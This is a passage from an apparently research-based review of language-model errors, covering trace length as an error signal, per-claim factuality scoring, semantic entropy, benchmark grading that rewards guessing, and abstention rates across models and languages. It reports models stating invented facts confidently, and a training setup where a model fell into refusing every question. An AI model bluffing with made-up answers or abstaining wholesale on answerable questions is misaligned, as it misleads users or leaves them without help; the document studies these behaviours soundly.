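Both findings make sense if ordinary models already write out their working in mathematics but not elsewhere. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B averaged 1,200 tokens on MATH-500 and 5,005 on AIME, so difficulty strongly affected its length. On TriviaQA, the ordinary Qwen2.5 model wrote only 17% more on average when it was wrong, while Skywork-OR1 wrote 73% more. Reasoning training may therefore extend to factual questions a pattern that ordinary models already show in mathematics. The last column of the table also suggests this, since all four models with reasoning are ahead of all four without it, though by only about 0.03 on average.

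### Hard questions or failing attempts?

Althoubi's AUROCs were calculated over easy and hard problems together, so difficulty alone could explain them. Devic and colleagues tried to hold difficulty fixed, using 10,000 mathematics problems with existing difficulty ratings based on another language model's judgments. Among problems with similar ratings, trace length still predicted errors better than chance. Because the ratings don't depend on the tested model's own failures, controlling for them avoids removing the effect of that model's uncertainty, but difficulty still varies within each group.

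Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared six reasoning models' attempts at the same question. On visual puzzles, the models that failed a puzzle wrote longer traces than those that solved it. On questions testing intuitive reasoning, traces that led to wrong answers were about 40% longer than those that led to right ones. People showed the reverse on the visual puzzles, perhaps because some of those who failed had given up early.

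On a third task, about relations between items, the result for the models depended on the analysis, and each model made only five to eight errors. Each model answered each question only once, so Wang can't show whether a model's long attempts at a question are worse than its short ones.

Althoubi's study, which collected eight answers per problem, indirectly tests whether short attempts at a problem are more reliable than long ones. It used several signals, including length, to weight the answers in a vote. If short attempts were much more reliable, giving them more weight should have helped, but across 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, no weighting significantly beat a plain majority vote. The test isn't very sensitive, because the weights left the chosen answer unchanged 98.5% of the time.

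### Words of doubt

For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, counting phrases such as "maybe" and "wait" was mostly another way of measuring length, although these phrases seem to express doubt directly. The count gave an AUROC of 0.807, but this fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing, when Althoubi statistically removed the part of the count that length predicts. Dividing the count by length instead gave 0.611. A similar overlap with length may be why Devic and colleagues' forking tokens did about as well as length.

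That may not hold for every task. Wang found that failed traces on the visual puzzles contained 0.43 more hedging phrases per 1,000 characters than successful ones, after controlling for trace length, the puzzle and the model. On the relations task, failed traces instead contained more repetition. *SELFDOUBT* suggests another refinement, weighing expressions of doubt against signs that the model then checked its work.

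### What one long trace is worth

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, tested the more recent models Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1, in versions with roughly 24 to 31 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, three times each. When the models' results were pooled, the median trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones, depending on the benchmark. Yet the lengths overlapped so much that the average AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones by trace length was only 0.686.

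Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and trace length predicts its errors with an AUROC of 0.70, both close to the figures for Gemma 4. Suppose also that the logarithms of trace length follow bell curves of the same width for right and wrong answers. About 23% of the right answers then have a longer trace than the median wrong answer. Out of 1,000 answers, 183 right ones and 100 wrong ones have a trace at least that long, so an answer with such a trace has a 65% chance of being right.

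Under the same assumptions, when a trace is exactly as long as the median wrong one, the estimated chance of error rises only from 20% to 25%. More extreme lengths are better evidence. Of the traces longer than 95% of the right ones, 48% lead to a wrong answer, but they include only 18% of the model's errors.

The result also depends on how often the model is wrong to begin with. Magistral 1.1 got only 44% of the SuperGPQA questions right. If the overlap were the same there, the chances of error would be:

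| Model's accuracy | Any trace | Long trace | Shorter trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 20% | 35% | 14% |
| 44% | 56% | 74% | 45% |

"Long" means at least as long as the median trace for wrong answers. In the bottom row, nearly half of the answers with shorter traces are also wrong, so near the edge of a model's competence a short trace is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

A user also has to know what counts as long for the model and the kind of question. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-32B averaged 7,219 tokens with reasoning on and Olmo-3-Think-7B averaged 15,083, so a 10,000-token trace would be long for Qwen but short for Olmo. Such differences between models may account for part of the gap in length between right and wrong traces when Braun and colleagues pool their three models.

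Other properties of a trace carry information that length does not. Braun and colleagues sorted the traces into ten groups of similar length and measured each signal within the groups. The score for length fell to 0.524, as it had to when length varied so little within each group. The score for the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions barely changed, from 0.673 to 0.658. But right and wrong traces overlap in entropy as well. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), uncertainty declined similarly over both, and the averages clearly differed only in some stretches.

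A user who can't see the trace can still ask the question several times and check whether the answers agree. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, agreement among eight answers had an AUROC of 0.918 on MATH-500, compared with 0.868 for length, and it also did better on the other four benchmarks (0.805 against 0.739). But agreement can mislead when a model repeats the same wrong answer, which Althoubi found was more likely with reasoning on. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 38% to 51%.

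## Long factual answers: errors per answer and errors per claim

A biography contains dozens of separate claims, usually some true and some false, so it matters whether a grader counts errors per answer or per claim. This choice doesn't arise for a mathematics problem with one final answer, which is either right or wrong.

### Checking claims one at a time

*FActScore* (2023) set out the method that much later work follows. A program splits an answer into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks each of them against a knowledge source such as Wikipedia. The answer's score is its factual precision:

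precision = *S* / *n*,

where *n* is the number of claims and *S* is the number that the source supports. The error rate per claim is 1 minus the precision.

According to *OpenFActScore* (2025), the score assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. The assumption of equal importance causes trouble in long answers. If an answer names the wrong genus as the larger of two, then adds 19 true claims about orchids, its precision is 95%. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) calculated precision cumulatively through answers whose key claim was false, and found that it started low and rose as true minor claims accumulated.

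Precision also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. A common remedy, described in *FactCorrector* (2026), is F1@K, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target *K*, capped at 1. This score can favour the model that makes more errors. *Evaluating the Relevance of Uncertainty Estimators for LLM Hallucination* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) used it with *K* = 32 for encyclopedic answers. Llama-2-7B averaged 35 claims with a precision of 37%, and Llama-2-13B averaged 19 claims with a precision of 42%. The smaller model scored higher, 0.38 against 0.31, although it made roughly twice as many unsupported claims per answer.

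The checkers also make mistakes. Zhao and colleagues compared three of them with human judgments of 786 claims from biographies. *FActScore*'s checker agreed with the humans on only 70% of the claims, largely because it uses a single Wikipedia page. It rejected the claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because that fact is on the film's page, not the page of the actor the biography was about. SAFE, which uses Google Search, agreed on 84%. Wei and others introduced it in 2024 along with LongFact, a set of prompts on many subjects that call for long answers. Zhao and colleagues' own checker, which searches Google only for claims that Wikipedia doesn't support, agreed on 89%.

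### A rise from 27% to 85%

The most dramatic figures for length come from labeling each answer as a whole. Agnimo and colleagues report that for Llama-2-13B-chat, a 2023 model, 27% of responses in the shortest fifth contained a hallucination, compared with 85% in the longest fifth. Length predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.75 for this model, higher than any uncertainty measure in the study.

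For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had collected these responses by giving six models source material and asking them to answer everyday questions, summarise news or describe businesses. Human annotators marked every passage the material didn't support, including true ones. Agnimo and colleagues counted a response as hallucinated if it had at least one marked passage, so a 300-word response with one marked passage counted the same as a 300-word response with ten.

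With a label like that, extra claims alone can produce a steep rise, as in the earlier arithmetic. If errors are independent, every claim is equally reliable and the longest responses have six times as many claims as the shortest, the share of them with an error is

1 − 0.73⁶ = 0.85,

which is the reported figure.

A sixfold difference may be too much to assume. With three times as many claims, a constant rate would give only 61%, and reaching 85% would take about twice the error rate per claim of the short responses. But even a higher rate in the longest fifth wouldn't show that length was responsible, because the dataset mixes three tasks. These are the figures for Llama-2-13B, with approximate lengths worked out from the counts and densities that Niu and colleagues report:

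| Task | Average length (words) | Marked passages per 100 words | Responses with at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarising news | 88 | 0.41 | 31% |
| Answering questions | 138 | 0.48 | 40% |
| Describing businesses | 177 | 1.53 | 95% |

The business descriptions are about twice as long as the summaries. Doubling the length of a summary at a constant error rate would raise the share with an error from 31% to about 52% (1 − 0.69²), far short of the descriptions' 95%. Most of the difference therefore comes from the task. The models had to turn structured data into prose, and they often handled the data badly. For example, some read a blank field as "no", which the annotators marked as unsupported.

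The mix of tasks alone could produce nearly the whole rise. Even if length made no difference within any task, a shortest fifth of only summaries would have errors in 31% of responses, and a longest fifth with four business descriptions for every answered question would have errors in 84%. The real mix is probably less extreme, but *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns that evaluations on this dataset should allow for the difference between tasks.

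Within each fifth, length was close to useless, with average AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.57. Some of that drop is inevitable because lengths vary less within a fifth. Agnimo and colleagues say that their groups don't isolate a causal effect of length.

### Does the rate per claim rise too?

GPT-4o's precision also fell as its answers got longer, though by much less. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues described earlier, where the only task was writing biographies of 183 famous and obscure people, its precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500.

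The four-point fall understates the loss of precision later in the text because it compares averages over whole texts, including their openings. Precision at 200 words was 92.2%. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, and the opening of a long biography is as accurate as a short biography, precision was about 90% in the second hundred words and about 89% in the next three hundred. The error rate thus nearly doubles after the first hundred words, from 5.5% to about 10%, and then hardly changes.

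Labeling each answer as a whole would hide all this. In one of the experiments, GPT-4o's biographies averaged 60 claims after the first sentence, with a precision of 90.8%. If errors were independent, more than 99% of these biographies would contain at least one error.

### Three possible causes

One explanation for the falling precision is that errors spread: a false statement early on leads the model to make others that fit it. Zhao and colleagues tested this by falsifying the first sentence of each biography and having GPT-4o continue from there. In their example, Harrison Ford's date of birth moved by a day and a year. Precision for the original and altered versions was:

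| Version | First sentence (%) | Second sentence (%) | All sentences after the first (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 97.08 | 92.01 | 90.79 |
| First sentence falsified | 82.95 | 91.50 | 91.17 |

The planted error had almost no effect on the text that followed. This is good evidence against the idea that one error generally leads to others, but little else in a biography depends on an exact date of birth. A wrong profession might cause more errors.

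The amount of preceding text the model has to take into account doesn't explain the decline in accuracy either. Zhao and colleagues asked for a biography in two sections and scored only the second, which was always 200 words on the person's career. The first section, on the person's early life, varied in length. Precision in the career section was 92.50% after about 100 words of early life and 92.26% after about 400. When the first section covered personal life instead, precision rose slightly as that section got longer.

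Zhao and colleagues favour the remaining explanation, facts exhaustion, in which a model uses its most reliable facts first and falls back on less reliable ones when it must keep writing. They compared 400-word answers on a single topic, such as early life, with 400-word answers split equally between two topics, using the same pairs of topics in both conditions. The answers were equally long, but the single-topic ones had to cover their topic in more depth. The single-topic answers had lower precision for every pair of topics, by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points. For early life and career, precision was 86.02% with one topic per answer and 88.27% with two.

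Precision again drops more in the added text than in the average for the whole answer. Under the same assumptions as before, the second 200 words on a topic had a precision of about 84%, compared with 88% for the first 200. This drop within a single topic may also explain why accuracy levels off in ordinary biographies, where a model is free to move on to the person's films or awards when it has nothing more to say about their childhood.

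Of the three causes, only running out of facts depends on the limits of the model's knowledge. Spreading errors or a long context could cause mistakes even when the model's knowledge of the subject is thorough. If the model is running out of facts, it reaches the edge of its competence partway through the answer, at a point that depends on the subject. A 500-word answer may be reliable for a famous actor but mostly guesswork for a minor one. The smaller fall for subjects other than people (1.2 points) would make sense if GPT-4o had more facts to draw on for them, although Zhao and colleagues tested the causes only on biographies.

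When a model runs out of facts, its padding also becomes a source of error. Asked for 400 words on the early life of the actor Doug Sheehan, GPT-4o wrote that he was "exposed to the entertainment industry from a young age". A fact-checker has to treat that phrase as a claim, even though it might read as filler.

### Does the model run out, or fail to retrieve?

One of Zhao and colleagues' examples doesn't fit their explanation well. GPT-4o's 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru had him as Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court from February 2010. Its 200-word biography said he became Chief Justice there in 2009, which they mark as an error. The longer answer gave a different date for a fact already in the shorter one, rather than adding a new, less certain fact.

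*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on 3,000 factual questions, asked both one at a time and in groups of five on the same topic. Nearly all the models did better when the questions were asked separately. When a model was right in one format and wrong in the other, the error was usually in the long answer, so the model had the fact but failed to produce it there.

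Within the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first requested fact to 30.1% for the fifth. The questions fixed which facts the model had to give, so the drop can't be explained by the model running out of facts it knew well. But the later questions may have been harder, because another model wrote them from Wikipedia articles, which tend to begin with the basics, and the study's main text doesn't mention shuffling them. If the order itself did lower accuracy, this result conflicts with GPT-4o's stable accuracy after a long opening section, perhaps because the models here were much smaller.

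Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also report that accuracy on the next question fell from 45% to 24% after three wrong answers in a row, and rose from 30% to 57% after four right ones. They take this as evidence that errors snowball. However, half of their topics came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed, and this mix alone could produce the pattern. Suppose that a model gets 60% of questions right on half the topics and 20% on the other half, and that no answer influences the next. After three errors, the topic is probably one of the hard ones, and the chance that the next answer is correct is 24%. After four correct answers, it is 60%. Both are close to the reported figures.

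Part of the measured decline in accuracy could also come from the checker rather than GPT-4o, because the checker counts a claim as an error when it can't find support through Wikipedia or Google. Obscure true details are harder to support than well-known ones, and longer answers on one topic presumably contain more of them. The checker disagreed with people on 11% of claims, which is more than the 5.5% to 9.5% error rates it was measuring. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that errors in long answers were more often unsupported claims than claims the evidence contradicted. Having people check the late claims in long answers would show how much of the decline is real.

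### Are late sentences less accurate?

Later sentences in a long answer are usually less accurate than earlier ones, but the biggest drop comes at the start. In Zhao and colleagues' biographies, precision fell by five points from the first sentence to the second, and by little more than a point over the rest of the biography. The first sentence tends to state who the person is and when they were born, which a model is likely to know.

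In RAGTruth, text marked as wrong or unsupported was much more common towards the end of answers to questions and news summaries. The models had source material for these tasks, but a long answer can exhaust a source as small as three short passages. Invented additions were considerably more common than contradictions of the source, especially in answers to questions. Business descriptions had relatively more errors in the first half, where the models often got attributes such as parking or Wi-Fi wrong, so a reader who distrusted only the last paragraph would miss them.

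### Evidence from 2026

None of the 2026 studies here repeats Zhao and colleagues' experiment on a newer model. *Beyond Precision* comes closest to disputing the result. It compared long answers from several models and concluded that greater length was neither necessary nor sufficient for better factuality. Only Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, whose answers were overly long, showed a trade-off between precision and recall, even though it had the highest precision of all the models on biographies. These findings are compatible with a model running out of knowledge as its answer gets longer. A model that knows more can write more before its accuracy suffers, so comparisons between models can hide a decline within each of them.

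*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) asked for short, neutral or detailed answers to 50 questions with source texts supplied. The short answers looked more faithful to the sources, but the order reversed after a statistical correction for length. The paper concludes that detailed answers contain more supported claims for the amount they attempt. However, the sample is small, and the correction is hard to interpret because the instruction determined the length, so removing the effect of length also removes much of the effect of the instruction.

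*Only Say What You Know* (2026) tested a system that marks each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable before composing an answer, and randomly flipped some of the marks. Answers became substantially longer when unreliable steps were marked reliable, and shorter when reliable steps were marked unreliable. Treating guesses as knowledge was enough to lengthen the answers without any request for more words, whereas in Zhao and colleagues' experiments the requested word count pushed GPT-4o past what it knew.

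## Questions a model cannot answer: invented facts in a confident tone

Sometimes a model doesn't know the answer when it starts to reply. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of co-author Adam Tauman Kalai and telling it to give a day and month only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Each reply was only a date, so its length and wording could not distinguish it from a correct one. The only sign that the replies were unreliable was that they disagreed with each other.

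### Confabulation

In neurology, confabulation means producing false memories without intending to deceive. It occurs in some patients with brain damage, including people with Korsakoff syndrome, a memory disorder. A patient who has spent weeks in hospital might describe working at the office yesterday and believe it.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines confabulations as model outputs that are fluent, wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details, such as the random seed used to pick among likely words. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, one model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. The definition excludes errors that a model makes every time, such as a misconception learned from its training data.

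This definition of confabulation is narrower than one that covers any invention that fills a gap in knowledge. It is easier to test because an experimenter can ask a model the same question again without having to know what the model knows, which can't be looked up.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues' measure, semantic entropy, does this systematically. The researchers sample several answers to a question, then use a language model to group those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. The spread over the groups is

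SE(*x*) = −Σ *P*(*c* | *x*) log *P*(*c* | *x*),

where *x* is the question, *P*(*c* | *x*) is the probability that an answer has the meaning *c*, and the sum runs over all the meanings found. In the simplest version, *P*(*c* | *x*) is just the share of sampled answers in the group.

Suppose a model answers a question about sotorasib ten times, giving G12C six times, in whatever words, and G12D four times. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10 ≈ 2.30 if all ten differed. Without grouping by meaning, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" would count as three different answers, and the entropy would be above 0 even though every answer named the same city.

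The researchers tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The method can also group answers wrongly. In one case it flagged a confabulation where there was none, because some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998, and it treated these as different meanings.

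Like any check on agreement, the measure misses errors that a model repeats, which Althoubi found more likely with reasoning switched on.

### Why a model answers at all

Part of the explanation lies in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of the paper with the birthday example, prove that a model which can't tell valid statements from errors must also generate errors. Their proof turns the language model into a classifier, which accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then

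error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

Here |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates. A person's name doesn't indicate the right date, so the misclassification rate is high for any birthday missing from the training data, and a well-calibrated model has to produce false dates.

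For facts with no pattern, the error rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. That share estimates how much the model has never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts corrections from this figure. For a perfectly calibrated model, they come to about 1 percentage point with a billion training examples but about 12 points with a million, so the result is of little use for small datasets.

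A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid all these errors, and later training could teach a model to say so when it should. Kalai and colleagues blame grading for the fact that models still guess. Suppose a model's guess has a probability *p* of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing is worth *p* on average and abstaining is worth nothing. Even a random birthday is worth 1/365 of a point. If a wrong answer instead costs *L* points, guessing is worth

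*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). The expected scores are:

| Chance that the guess is right | Abstain, any rule | Guess, no penalty | Guess, penalty of 1 | Guess, penalty of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0 | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

A penalty of 3 makes guessing worthwhile only above 75% confidence. (*Why Language Models Hallucinate* prints a penalty of 2 for that threshold, but its own formula gives 3, as does the journal version.)

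Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. The researchers argue that this affects models because developers use benchmark scores to choose their data, methods and models. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA and got more than three-quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

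### What happens when the scoring changes

Kalai and colleagues also used SimpleQA to test a simple remedy on four more capable models. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they weren't, it abstained. This is roughly semantic entropy with two samples. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the accuracies and net scores (correct minus wrong) in the paper:

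| Model | Correct, without check | Correct, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed many more wrong answers than right ones, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. Some errors survive because two samples can agree by chance. A model that is equally likely to give either of two answers will repeat itself half the time.

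When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the models did better even without the check. Announcing a penalty of 1 raised Grok 4's net score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. But the models still guessed too much. At announced penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain from every question.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores would discourage a useful remedy, but not that grading created the habit. Training experiments are more direct evidence. *KARL* (2026) reports that rewarding only correct answers during training completely suppressed abstention. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave Qwen3-8B the same reward for expressing uncertainty as for a correct answer. The model, which had rarely abstained, then abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions, and its accuracy on the ones it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. The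 share of all its replies that were wrong fell from more than half to about 27%. It also lost some correct answers, but less than 15% of them.

Rewarding abstention is risky because a model can collect the full reward by never answering. *KARL* describes such an "abstention trap", with one training setup quickly reaching 100% abstention.

Incentives don't explain why a model abstains on one question and invents an answer to the next. A study by Anthropic, which Naru News (2026) summarises in *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?*, suggests a mechanism. In the model it examined, a circuit that produced "I don't know" was on by default, and a familiar name switched it off. This could happen even when the model lacked the requested fact, and the model then made something up. On that account, a model is less likely to invent facts about people whose names it doesn't recognise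 than about people whose names it recognises but about whom it has little information. Ivgi and colleagues' experiment provides a counterexample, since none of their models abstained when asked about a non-existent manga artist, but those models were older and mostly small.

### Does a confident tone track error?

Confident wording is common in wrong answers because it is common in all answers. Zhou and others, in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), found that the models of the time seldom expressed uncertainty, even when they were wrong. When prompted to express their confidence, they were overconfident, and on average 47% of their confident answers were wrong. A confident tone therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Determining whether it makes an error more likely would require comparing that figure with the error rate of the less confident answers.

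*Wrong with Confidence* made that comparison and found that unhedged answers were wrong less often than hedged ones. The same data bear on a widely repeated claim that models use 34% more confident language when they are wrong. The claim usually circulates as a January 2025 finding by MIT researchers, with no names or paper title, so there is no primary study to assess. If the absence of a hedge counts as confident language, then by the hedging rates in *Wrong with Confidence*, confident language is about 15% less common in wrong answers than in right ones. Emphatic words such as "certainly" might behave differently, but the 34% figure deserves no weight until someone produces the study behind it.

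Asking a model for a numerical confidence score instead of judging its tone may not help. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small Qwen and Llama models multi-step arithmetic problems with a wrong result planted in an earlier step. When the models had to state their confidence, their scores collapsed to two values, and the error rate was about the same for both.

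A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity could tell problems with the planted error from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. But the same classifier was close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong, so better access to the models' internal state would not by itself have provided the missing warning. These results come from models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on one artificial task. For the reasoning models in Devic and colleagues' study, stated confidence predicted errors about as well as trace length did.

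There is less evidence on fluency. Sui and others, in *Confabulation* (2024), compared hallucinated and truthful texts from existing benchmarks and found that the hallucinated ones were more story-like and more coherent. This is plausible, since an invented account can be made coherent without having to fit the facts. But how the benchmarks' makers obtained the false texts could explain some of the difference, and the result doesn't show that a reader could identify a false answer by its fluency.

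Sometimes the error lies in the confident wording itself. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that many answers were accurate, but several models stated rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, and chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. A qualification such as "in England" or "as of last year" would have made some of these statements true, whereas a general "I think" would have left the reader no better informed. All these results concern English, and a confident tone may be a worse guide in languages that a model handles less well.

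### Models that decline to answer

Abstention is the clearest way for a model to signal that it lacks an answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, measured it by giving models without search tools 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. The prompt, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, instructs models to give the answer without explanation and states that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. The resulting answers are so short that they have hardly any tone to judge. For example, the correct answer to a question about the heating value of coal coke is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, and a wrong answer in the paper is "28.0 million Btu per short ton".

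The main score is

100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*),

where *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining replies. This is the scoring rule with a penalty of 1. A model that abstained every time would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*), the share of wrong answers among all the replies that were not correct. People can easily mistake this for the chance that an answer is wrong. The table gives both, with some figures worked out from the published scores and partially correct answers left out of the last column. Its bottom row comes from a newer version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy:

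| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Wrong among answers given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1) | 79% | 12% | about 57% | 13% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate in the table. It abstained often, and Jackson and colleagues are right that it was more reliable than models of similar accuracy that guessed more. But it had learned so little of the material that more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

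Claude Fable 5.2, by contrast, usually answers correctly, and it has the highest accuracy and net score on the current leaderboard. But when it doesn't produce the correct answer, it gives a wrong one more often than not, despite the instruction to abstain. It improves on the 2025 models mostly by knowing more. Its errors are rarer, but the benchmark provides no evidence that they are easier to spot.

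Guessing isn't inevitable, though. Artificial Analysis lists a hallucination rate of 4% for two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon. The small model LFM3-1.7B has the next lowest rate, 8%, so a low rate doesn't require broad knowledge.

Two earlier models show how much abstention alone can affect hallucination rates. *KGHaluBench* (2026) checks responses against descriptions of the people and things they are about. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both matched the description 38.8% of the time, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of the questions and Gemma on 58.7%. The remainder implies that Llama abstained on about 31% and Gemma on under 3%. However, frequent abstention leaves users without answers, and GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of the questions. The paper recommends that a model that abstains at least tell the user where to find the answer.

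### Is "bullshit" the better word?

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that "hallucination" is the wrong word for a model's invented facts. They prefer "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. For Frankfurt, a liar tries to make others believe something false, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. They distinguish soft bullshit, which is indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, which also involves misleading people about the speaker's aims (The Decoder, *ChatGPT isn't hallucinating, it's spreading "soft bullshit"*). They think ChatGPT clearly produces the soft kind. Whether it produces the hard kind depends on whether a program can have intentions, or whether its designers' intentions are enough.

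Critics of the term "hallucination" argue that it implies faulty perception, though a language model perceives nothing. They say it also suggests that the system usually reports what it perceives and only occasionally malfunctions, which could lead people to overestimate it and look for fixes that don't exist. "Confabulation" doesn't imply perception, but it still suggests a malfunction, even though a model produces true and false statements by the same process.

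One reply is that the outputs are not straightforwardly indifferent to truth. A model's answers to the same question agree more when they are right, which is why semantic entropy works. After the change of reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Qwen3-8B abstained mainly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, so something inside the model must differ between questions it can answer and questions it can't.

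Hicks and colleagues could respond that the model is only doing what it was rewarded for. That seems fair, and the guessing argument supports them, since a student who bluffs through an exam is close to Frankfurt's bullshitter. The argument also implies that the model's indifference results from how developers score answers, which they can change. But "bullshit" is too broad to diagnose individual errors. It covers both a misconception that a model repeats every time and an invented birthday that changes with every attempt, and repeating the question reveals only the second kind of error.

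## Thirty languages: length and invention where models are weak

Most of the experiments so far were in English, one of the languages models handle best. Comparing languages is another way to find the edge of a model's competence, since the same model may handle French well and Sindhi badly. If uncertainty makes models pad their answers, their longest answers should be in the languages they handle worst.

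*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 11 open models with up to 9 billion parameters on 51,133 questions in 30 languages other than English. GPT-4 wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles in each language, and the models answered from memory. A detector then compared the answers with the articles and marked each token as hallucinated or not.

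### Correcting the detector's counts

The detector is itself a language model, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and it makes mistakes. Its precision is the share of the tokens it flags that really are hallucinated. Its recall is the share of hallucinated tokens that it flags. The researchers estimated the true rate as

rate = (*P* × *D*) / (*R* × *N*),

where *P* is precision, *R* is recall, *D* is the number of flagged tokens and *N* is the number of tokens the model wrote. Multiplying by precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds back the hallucinations that the detector missed.

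Hebrew had the highest estimated rate, at 16.81% of tokens, and Sindhi the lowest, at 5.83%. Working backwards from these rates gives roughly how many tokens the detector flagged:

| Language | Flagged per 1,000 tokens | Precision | Recall | Estimated hallucinated per 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hebrew | 67 | 82.75% | 32.97% | 168 |
| Sindhi | 49 | 82.00% | 69.38% | 58 |

In Hebrew, the detector flags 67 tokens, of which about 55 are real hallucinations. It misses about two-thirds of all hallucinated tokens, so the estimated total is about 168.

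The detector flagged only 1.4 times as many tokens in Hebrew as in Sindhi, and the correction raised that ratio to 2.9. If the detector's recall in Hebrew had matched its average of 76%, the Hebrew estimate would have been 7.3%.

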